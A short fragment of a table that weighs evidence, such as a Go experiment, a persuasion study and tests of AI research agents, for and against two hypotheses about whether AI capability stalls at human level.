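| Models stall only where they have nothing but human text to learn from | Undermines it, because the cause is the data | Fits it | The Go experiment fits, but other fields lack a controlled comparison |
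| AI matches people at human speed and beats them without that restriction | Undermines it | Supports it | True of persuasion, in one study |
| New designs and far more computing power bring AI research up to the level of good researchers but no further | Supports it | Undermines it | Unknown, because the agents tested were still below that level |
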